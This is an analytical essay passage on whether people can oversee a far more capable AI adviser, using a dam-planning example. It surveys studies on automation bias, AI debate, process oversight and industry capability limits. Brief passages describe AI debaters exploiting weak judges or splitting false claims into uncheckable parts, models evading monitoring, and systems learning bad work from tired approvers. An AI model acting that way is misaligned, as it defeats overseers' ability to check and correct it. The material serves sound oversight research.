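Article 14 requires that overseers be *able* to understand the system, but doesn't establish that they do. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that the usual methods of testing products can't easily show whether oversight works. Measuring whether someone would notice a mistake that hasn't happened yet is much harder than measuring the strength of a steel cable.

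None of the three rules was written for a legislature voting on a dam. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* explains that the British rules cover only significant decisions about a person. They might apply to how much compensation a farmer gets for her flooded house, but not to the legislature's vote to build the dam.

Practice also lags behind the law. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, studied how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment. It found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

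### How reviewers behave

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they relied on an unproven assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warned that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency could buy a bad system, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when something went wrong. Green wanted institutions to take on more of the oversight, and evidence that people could do the job before any policy relied on them.

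Much of the newer evidence supports him. Wilson and colleagues describe a review, led by Vaccaro, of more than a hundred studies. It found that people and AI systems working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together led to losses in making decisions but gains in creating things. The combination did better than either alone when the AI was no better than the people, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The review doesn't show that oversight must fail, though, since Sterz and colleagues mention cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

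Overseeing a superior system is difficult, but it can be worthwhile even if most of the overseer's objections are wrong, provided that the system's mistakes are much more expensive than hers. Suppose 10 of an adviser's 1,000 dam plans have a serious fault. The inspector notices half of the faults, but also objects to 5% of the 990 sound plans. She then raises about 55 objections, of which 50 are mistaken. Anyone who looked only at the share of her objections that were right would dismiss her. But if a mistaken objection costs 2 million in delays and a faulty dam costs 500 million, her mistaken objections cost the country about 100 million and her correct ones save it 2,500 million.

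To object, though, the inspector has to be willing to admit that she doesn't know whether a plan is sound. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that an AI system would almost always get wrong, and randomly assigned people to answer with or without its advice. In three of the experiments, they told some participants that money was at stake. In the first of these, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

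| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI system, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: wrong answers prepared beforehand, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
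| 4: advice appears automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, people without money at stake were right 28% of the time on their own and 10% of the time with the AI, but their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Having money at stake led people to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

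Participants had no particular reason to suspect the advice was bad. If similar systems had usually served them well, relying on this one wasn't as foolish as the results make it look. They were also answering film trivia for a few cents, and nobody had trained them to find mistakes. A professional inspector would probably be more careful, but she would also have much better grounds for trusting her adviser, and so would find it even harder to say "I don't know" on the rare occasion when she should.

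Diligence alone doesn't guarantee effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as working out where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. The experts could have graded any of the answers themselves, but they didn't have time to check them all properly.

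AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make oversight harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents wear down the abilities overseers need. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests closely, a problem called "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans, actions and written reasoning faster than anyone can review them. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

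People who only approve work may gradually lose the skill to judge it and their sense of what the system is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators are then least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse, since developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve bad work, a system may learn to produce more of it.

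Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence is users' own reports. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but the argument about fatigue doesn't depend on anyone losing skill. Fatigue may also make the four conditions fail together, because a tired user has less self-control, learns less about what the agent is doing, and would rather finish the task than find a reason to stop it.

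### Could anyone oversee the dam plan?

The legislature can do a lot to ensure that its inspector meets three of the conditions. She has causal power if the law lets her block the plan and ministers can't ignore her. Leaving the old dam in place is an unattractive but real option.

Whether someone voting on a plan can oversee it or only sign it off depends largely on her workload. If the plan runs to 60,000 pages and she needs two minutes for each, reading it will take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If the vote is in three months, she will have to skim most of it, however conscientious she is.

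An overseer's intentions depend partly on who employs her and what happens when she refuses. Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring overseers to explain their decisions can backfire. If she must write a report each time she overrules the adviser but not when she agrees with it, she may let a plan through because she can't put her doubts into words. She will often be unable to do so when the adviser far outthinks her.

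The real obstacle is the knowledge condition, which requires her to know what could go wrong and what would reduce the risk. She knows that dams can fail and that she can refuse to sign. But refusing makes people safer only if the new dam is more dangerous than the old one, and she can't tell whether it is.

A better inspector wouldn't solve this, because the legislature can't find an engineer who can follow the reasoning, and a second AI system's approval would be just as hard for her to assess.

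Perhaps the adviser could teach the dam inspector some of what it knows, as AlphaZero taught the grandmasters. That would help, but she might lose some independence. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees an intensive-care warning system. After years of working with it, she judges danger in patients partly as the system does, even when she overrules it. An inspector who learned about dams from the adviser might similarly share its blind spots. She could then understand its plans better than anyone else but be poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

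So nobody can fully meet the knowledge condition for judging whether the design is right. If Sterz and colleagues are correct about responsibility, then no reviewer is responsible for that part of the plan.

### Overseeing the process instead

One reply is that people who can't judge an answer can still oversee the process that produced it. Hospital inspectors, for example, check that surgeons are qualified and that somebody investigates unexpected deaths, without repeating every operation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. Only the real-time layer requires someone to judge each answer as it comes.

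The inspector could find out a good deal about how the dam plan came about:

- whether the adviser received all the survey readings;
- whether anyone at the company changed its instructions after learning which villages were at risk;
- whether it is the same version that answered the 300 questions;
- whether it recorded its predictions about the boreholes before anyone drilled them;
- whether it worked from the priorities the residents had set.

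She can investigate all of this without understanding the design, and a bad answer to any of these questions would give her a reason to refuse that she could explain to anyone. She can meet all four conditions here, so her signature can be oversight of the process even though it is only sign-off on the engineering. The form she signs should make that distinction clear.

Process oversight can remove only some of the risk. Suppose 5% of the adviser's plans have a serious fault. In three-fifths of these, the cause is something an inspector of the process could discover, such as missing data or altered instructions. In the rest, the cause is a mistake in reasoning that no person can follow. Even a perfect inspector would only lower the rate from 5% to 2%. That is a large improvement, but people who hear that a plan has "passed inspection" may well assume it has no serious fault.

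People also need a reason to think that a good process leads to good answers. Doctors have one for clinical trials, because they have seen how treatments that did well in trials worked afterwards. For the adviser, that evidence would have to come from its record, which is open to the same doubt as before. Still, a careful process rules out some explanations for a bad plan, such as tampering, which the record alone can't do.

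The timing of oversight matters too. Baum and Laux distinguish intervening before a decision takes effect, reviewing decisions afterwards to improve later ones, and setting limits in advance. Reviewing afterwards suits a system that makes thousands of small decisions, such as when to adjust a gate by a few centimetres, but it can't help a village that a reservoir has already flooded.

Setting limits in advance is more promising. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene, but whose brake sensitivity people can adjust beforehand. The legislature could rule out any plan that floods the hospital or moves more than 20,000 people. The inspector can then enforce those limits with a map and a census, whatever the adviser's reasons were. But limits exclude only what people thought of beforehand, and many bad plans would satisfy them.

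Process oversight can also turn into sign-off. If the inspector only ticks a box to confirm that the company has sent a certificate about its instructions, she isn't overseeing the process any more than she was overseeing the design. The legislature would have to ask, for each check, whether she would have noticed if something had been wrong.

If a farmer asks the official who approved the plan why the reservoir has to cover *this* village, she will hear who supplied the data and who had access to the adviser. The farmer may be glad to know that nobody tampered with the plan, but she still won't know why she has to move.

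## Ways of deciding that keep understanding with people

An inspector who arrives after the plan is finished can't give the farmer a reason, so the legislature would have to change how it makes the decision. People have tried or proposed at least six ways to do this. None lets members follow reasoning they can't understand, but some leave members with reasons of their own, which they can give to the people who have to move.

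### Writing down a judgment first

Before the adviser reports, each member writes down what she would do about the old dam, how sure she is and why. Then she reads the advice and votes as she likes. The farmer can later look up what her representative thought before and after reading the advice, and how the representative explained the change.

The record helps members remember some things that the advice might otherwise overshadow. An engineer who has written that the rock near the third borehole worries her is less likely to forget it after reading 200 pages of confident advice. The record also shows how much influence the adviser had. If 40 of 100 members favoured the valley site before the advice and 92 did afterwards, at least 52 changed their minds, and anyone can ask them what persuaded them.

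Some evidence suggests that it matters whether people decide before or after seeing advice, as it did for the doctors in Xu's study. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice about the ingredients of a meal. One was to show the advice only after they had chosen. These methods made people follow wrong advice less often than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the most effective versions.

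When a member can't check the advice, her first opinion about the spillway is little more than a guess, and she would be foolish to stick to it. If she knows she will abandon it, she may soon write down anything at all. The legislature would do better to ask only for judgments that members can make, such as what they would give up to keep the villages together, or what they know about the valley that isn't on any map.

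### A menu with turning points

The adviser could also present several plans instead of recommending one, and say what would change its ranking of them. Caputo proposes a version of this, in which AI shows legislators which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

If the adviser's favourite plan moves 20,000 people and an alternative moves 12,000 but costs 2 billion more, the alternative costs an extra 250,000 for each person who gets to stay (2 billion ÷ 8,000). The adviser can report this figure as a turning point, above which members should choose the alternative if that is what sparing one person from moving is worth to them. Members need no engineering to decide, and their answer is a reason they can give the farmer. She can challenge it, perhaps by pointing out that the government spent twice as much per person to keep a motorway away from a richer town.

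The best evidence for menus comes from medicine, where "decision aids" set out a patient's options with the benefits and harms of each. A Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2017) pooled 105 trials with about 31,000 participants. Compared with people who got the usual care, those who used an aid scored about 13 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were about twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. Using an aid added less than three minutes to a consultation. But the figures in a decision aid usually come from earlier patients, and there is no similar record for the dam.

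Whoever writes the list of options can still steer the choice. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials like to offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender, which leaves present policy as the only acceptable option. The legislature could reduce this problem by letting anyone, including rival AI systems, submit a plan, and by adding it to the list if it does better than a listed plan on an aim that members care about.

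Opening up the list of options doesn't correct false cost estimates. If the alternative would actually cost 200 million more, the turning point is 25,000 per person, not 250,000. Members who rejected the alternative would then have sincerely given the farmer a reason based on a figure ten times too high.

### Opposed advisers before lay judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows much less than either. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

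*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two systems argue about that function, then about one step in it, then about which version of a library the program uses. A person can check the version in a minute without reading the rest of the program. Similarly, two systems arguing about the dam might narrow their dispute to whether someone entered a borehole reading in feet instead of metres.

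Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on laypeople in five experiments. The 507 participants each chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). In the debate conditions, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In another condition, a single AI adviser defended either the true or the false statement while the participant asked it questions.

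| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate in the table are all statistically significant. Another group discussed the question after the debate, but this didn't improve its accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Combining independent votes worked better than discussion.

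These results are encouraging but modest, since being right 57.6% of the time isn't much better than a coin flip. The people who judged debates alone also happened to start well below 50%, so part of their improvement may be regression to the mean. And the comparison is unfair to single advisers, because a real one wouldn't argue for the false answer so often. Still, the single-adviser condition shows that asking questions didn't protect people from an adviser who argued for the false answer.

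People's confidence after a debate was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of the whole pool. A legislature might therefore let members abstain if they are unsure after a debate, and treat many abstentions as a reason to wait.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate taught people anything beyond the answer by asking some participants about a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, but the plausible range is 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing.

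Replacing the human judges with a smaller, trusted AI system would be convenient, but the same study found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. On panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority.

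Earlier research suggests that debate is most useful when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Without that advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to the studies that Carro and colleagues review. Debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the system being overseen grew stronger. This is a problem for a legislature whose adviser is already far more capable than it is.

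Some researchers want AI systems to cooperate instead of compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This seems to suit the dam decision better, since the legislature needs to know where to drill more than it needs to know which system argued better.

### Arguments too long to check

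Debate has a known weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of smaller claims, at least one of which must be false, without anyone being able to work out which. The honest debater knows that the argument is bad but loses because they can't point to the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

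In their remedy, the critic puts a probability on each of the smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw. The system defending the argument must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the defender doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably do this, and the critic wins. They prove that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest defender without needing much more computing power than the defender.

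However, an honest defender can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities for its claims wouldn't overturn the conclusion. For example, a dam might be safe only if 200 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, the dam is 82% likely to be safe, but if each is 99.5% likely, that falls to 37%. Hardly anyone can tell 99.5% from 99.9%, so the argument is unstable and the method rejects it, even if every claim is true. If the dam has enough safety margin to survive any ten of the claims being false, the difference between 99.5% and 99.9% hardly matters and the argument can pass.

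This is rather attractive for dams because it favours plans with generous margins over clever plans in which everything has to go right, but the legislature would sometimes reject a delicate plan that was correct. The result is also a theorem about idealized debaters, and debate doesn't help unless people can judge the small claims at the end of the chain.

### Lindemann and Tizard

The best-known quarrel between scientific advisers took place in Britain before and during the Second World War. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had helped recruit scientists for the war effort, told the story in *Science and Government* (1961). He warned about societies in which "a handful of men" make the most important choices "in secret", without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on.

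From 1935 Henry Tizard chaired the committee that backed radar as Britain's defence against bombers. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, joined it that summer. He pressed for other ideas, including infrared detection and mines hung from parachutes in the bombers' path. After many quarrels two members resigned, and the minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann. Snow thought his removal had protected radar. R. V. Jones, a physicist who had studied under Lindemann, was among the critics who replied that Lindemann had supported radar too.

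When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann became his scientific adviser and Tizard lost most of his influence. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short paper about bombing German towns. It argued roughly as follows:

1. A bomber survives about 14 missions and carries about 3 tons each time, so it drops about 40 tons in all.
2. Each ton that lands on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless, so each bomber can make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
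3. Britain will produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.
4. If only half their bombs hit Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there will lose their homes.
5. This will break the people's spirit.

Tizard concluded that the estimate of the damage was five times too high, since he expected fewer bombers and worse aim. The physicist Patrick Blackett independently calculated that it was six times too high. According to Snow, the postwar survey showed that it was ten times too high.

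It is hard to say how much harm came from relying on Lindemann. He didn't start the policy, since the Air Staff had ordered attacks on built-up areas in February, six weeks before his paper. More than 55,000 of Bomber Command's aircrew and several hundred thousand German civilians died in the bombing war, but it would be unfair to attribute all those deaths to his paper. It strengthened the case for bombing, though, when Blackett and others wanted more long-range aircraft to protect Atlantic convoys. Lindemann was also the one scientist the prime minister really trusted, and the prime minister seldom listened to the people who objected.

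Tizard could find the mistake within weeks because Lindemann's argument fitted on a page and its assumptions were easy to see, but he couldn't make Churchill act on it. Arithmetic also couldn't show whether people who had lost their homes would stop supporting the war, which was the most important step in the argument. Lindemann relied on a survey of air raids on Hull and Birmingham, but the scientists who ran it concluded in their report, finished that April, that morale had not broken down in either city. Any minister could have understood that conclusion without doing any arithmetic.

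The government even asked a layman, the High Court judge John Singleton, what bombing could achieve over the next eighteen months. His report in May was cautious enough for both sides to find support in it, and the bombing continued.

Snow's hero, Tizard, could be wrong as well. In June 1940 Jones, who was 28, told Churchill that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Tizard was sceptical, and so was Lindemann until Jones persuaded him. That night an aircraft went up to look for a beam and found one. If Churchill had replaced Lindemann with Tizard, he might have had better advice about bombing but worse advice about the beams. He needed advisers who disagreed, an equal hearing for each of them, and a test like that flight to settle the matter. A legislature that hired a rival AI system but let only the first one brief its leaders would repeat much of his mistake.

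### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random, who study a question, hear witnesses and write a report. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say a citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 people. They cite research in which people who took part in such discussions learned a good deal and moved towards more considered views. They also cite research in which citizens were more willing to accept even unwelcome decisions if they thought the process was fair.

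Panels are most useful here when they report to other citizens. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen Oregon voters have spent several days on a ballot measure and then written a one-page statement, which the state has sent to voters. Researchers led by John Gastil found that voters who read a statement knew more about the measure. A panel on the dam could write a similar page for the farmer, explaining in her neighbours' words which villages the plan floods, what the alternatives cost and which of the adviser's claims nobody has been able to check.

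A small panel can leave out a whole group of people. If tenants make up 3% of the population, a random panel of 100 has about a 5% chance of including none (0.97^100). The organizers can prevent this by reserving places for tenants, but only if they realize beforehand that tenants need to be represented.

The panel can't follow the adviser's reasoning any better than the legislature can. Its members will also spend weeks listening to experts, who may include the adviser, and a very persuasive adviser could win over 100 people in a room more easily than a whole country. Lafont's objection to blind deference also applies, because the panel will have learned things the public hasn't, and a citizen who adopts its conclusion without its reasons is deferring blindly to the panel instead of the adviser. The panel should therefore publish its reasons, including those of the minority, and leave the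 decision to others.

Enríquez and colleagues think AI could bring many more people into such discussions by translating, moderating and summarizing thousands of contributions, though they warn that summaries tend to leave out minority views. They want AI to help people deliberate, not reach conclusions for them. In the valley, the legislature should at least use a different AI system from the one whose plan the panel is studying.

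### Stages, expiry dates and reserved decisions

The legislature could approve the dam in stages, first the drilling, then the foundations, then the filling of the reservoir, and learn something from each. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan has a flaw that would cost 1 billion, and digging the foundations would reveal the flaw 60% of the time. Being able to stop at that point is worth about 60 million on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 1 billion), less whatever the legislature has already spent. If pausing to look at the results costs 5 million, the pause is well worth the money.

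Carrying out a decision in stages is useful only if people can still stop when they learn something. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, killing 11 people. Filling a reservoir slowly gives engineers time to notice leaks, but they let this one fill faster than they first planned, and the main outlet wasn't ready.

Expiry dates apply the same idea to the adviser's powers. If its authority over the spillway gates ends after five years, members have to vote to continue it, rather than having to organize a campaign to stop it. In 1976 Colorado passed the first American "sunset" law, which closed certain agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Dozens of states copied it, but several later dropped or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

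If nobody could replace the adviser, members would have to renew its powers even if they wanted them to lapse. The law could allow renewal only if the staff had run the gates without the adviser for a week in the past year. Members would then know they could let the powers lapse, and the staff would get some practice.

The legislature can also reserve some decisions for people. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on using AI in government, argues that requiring a person to approve every decision would lose the benefits of speed and scale. It suggests keeping human oversight where it is essential, such as when someone deploys a powerful new model or lets a system into a new domain, and relaxing it elsewhere. Decisions about new domains are especially worth reserving because Rost's legislature gives its power away one domain at a time. For the dam, members would also reserve the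 choice of which villages to flood. They would still depend on the adviser to tell them the consequences of each choice, and a flooded village could not be restored, however the stages and votes were scheduled.

### Limiting the gap itself

The methods so far try to cope with an adviser that is far ahead of people. Another approach is to stop it from getting so far ahead, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits for this purpose on 30 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits together. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

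*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a reason for limits that would apply even to an adviser with no bad intentions: a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist had put forward a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words (strictly, word fragments) that actually come next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among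 eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out:

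- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after they learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
- Companies could cheat at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse although the model is no weaker.
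- A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend.

He would also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

The drawback about reinforcement learning is partly a matter of degree, which Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. That would give people more time, but the gap would keep growing.

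Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. The proposed measures also don't show whether a legislature can understand advice about dams, because two systems with the same overall score might differ greatly in how far they outthink engineers and how clearly they can explain a spillway.

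A legislature could set its own limit, without waiting for the companies, by accepting only plans its engineers can follow. Suppose 1% of the best adviser's dams would have a serious flaw, compared with 3% of a weaker adviser's. If engineers can follow the weaker adviser's plans and catch half the flaws, 1.5% of its dams would still have one. The legislature would then be accepting an extra half a percentage point of risk so that somebody in the country understands the reasons for the design. Many people would think that worthwhile for a dam, but far fewer would for a cancer drug. The calculation also depends on the 1% figure, which the legislature has no good way to check.

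### What works for which advice

How much each method helps depends on how people could find out that the advice was wrong.

| Way of deciding | The principal can check it (a conflict between two laws) | A trusted test can check it (a concrete recipe) | There is only a record (a harvest forecast) | Errors appear too late (a nuclear waste store) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing advice | Helps people spot mistakes | Adds little | Lets people compare their forecasts with the adviser's | Protects judgments about values only |
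| Menu with turning points | People can check every option | People can test every option | Shows trade-offs, with figures taken on trust | The same, and nobody may ever learn if the figures were right |
| Opposed advisers | A rival finds the error and a clerk confirms it | A rival suggests a harder test | Rivals can make competing predictions | May expose hidden assumptions |
| Citizens' panel | Can explain the answer to the public | Can explain the test | Can ask whether the record is relevant | Can say how much risk to leave to later generations |
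| Stages and expiry dates | Seldom needed | Test before the next stage | Renew or dismiss after each harvest | Little help once people have sealed the store |
| A limit on the gap | Not needed | Not needed | Helps if people can follow a weaker adviser | The same, and no other method does as much |

The methods help most where advice was already checkable, and least in the last column. But a large plan rarely consists of only one kind of advice. The claim about the rock under the dam can be turned into one that drilling can test, and rivals are good at finding such claims. The spillway's behaviour in a once-in-five-hundred-years flood belongs in the last column, so the legislature might insist on a simpler spillway that its engineers can understand.

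The order matters if a legislature uses several methods together. Members have to write down their own views before anyone shows them a menu of options, and the panel should hear the rivals before it writes its page.

### Slower than the competition

All of this takes time, and Enríquez and colleagues hold that people can't rush the work of understanding one another without losing what makes deliberation valuable. But groups that skip that work will act sooner. If one company's board studies its adviser's plan for a month and a rival's board approves a similar plan in an hour, the rival may win the market, and in a few years every surviving board may be approving plans that quickly.

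Delaying the decision about the dam adds fairly little risk. If the old dam has a 20% chance of failing within thirty years, spread evenly, it has about a 0.74% chance of failing in any one year. Six months of menus, rivals and panels therefore add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. If a failure of the new dam would be just as bad, the delay is worth it if the process lowers the chance of that failure by more than 0.4 points. If the old dam has started to crack, it is more likely to fail during the delay, so it is better to decide quickly.

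Nor is checking always slow. The test flight in 1940 took one night. Members can write down their views in an afternoon, and rival systems can produce objections in minutes. For emergencies, people can set the rules beforehand, as with the spillway gates. (AI systems can be slow as well. The author of *Building Political Superintelligence* asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, and they expanded a constitution of under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while getting almost nothing done.)

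The objection is much stronger for companies and countries that compete directly. Suppose two companies each gain 10 a year if both are careful and 6 if both rush, but if only one rushes, it gains 14 and the careful one gets 4. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 6 even if neither is reckless.

*Building Political Superintelligence* suggests that a company could promise to let outsiders review and halt its work on the condition that its competitors do the same, as countries do in arms control. In the example, a company that broke this promise would gain an extra 4 units a year until its competitor noticed, then lose 4 units a year once both were rushing. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if cheating is discovered quickly, but not if a year's lead is enough to win permanently, as many people in the industry fear.

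That fear is one reason the companies have begun asking for common rules. OpenAI argues for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also raise standards, because good employees choose careful companies and rivals then copy those companies. He admits the race to the bottom is very real, and calls for legislation that includes testing, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Faisal, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks.

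Laws can remove the advantage of rushing only among the people they bind. A country that can't bind its rivals may have to let machines act quickly in matters such as defence against cyberattacks, and accept that nobody will understand some of those decisions until afterwards. That reason for haste doesn't apply to the dam, since no other country gains if the people of the valley take until autumn to decide which villages to flood.
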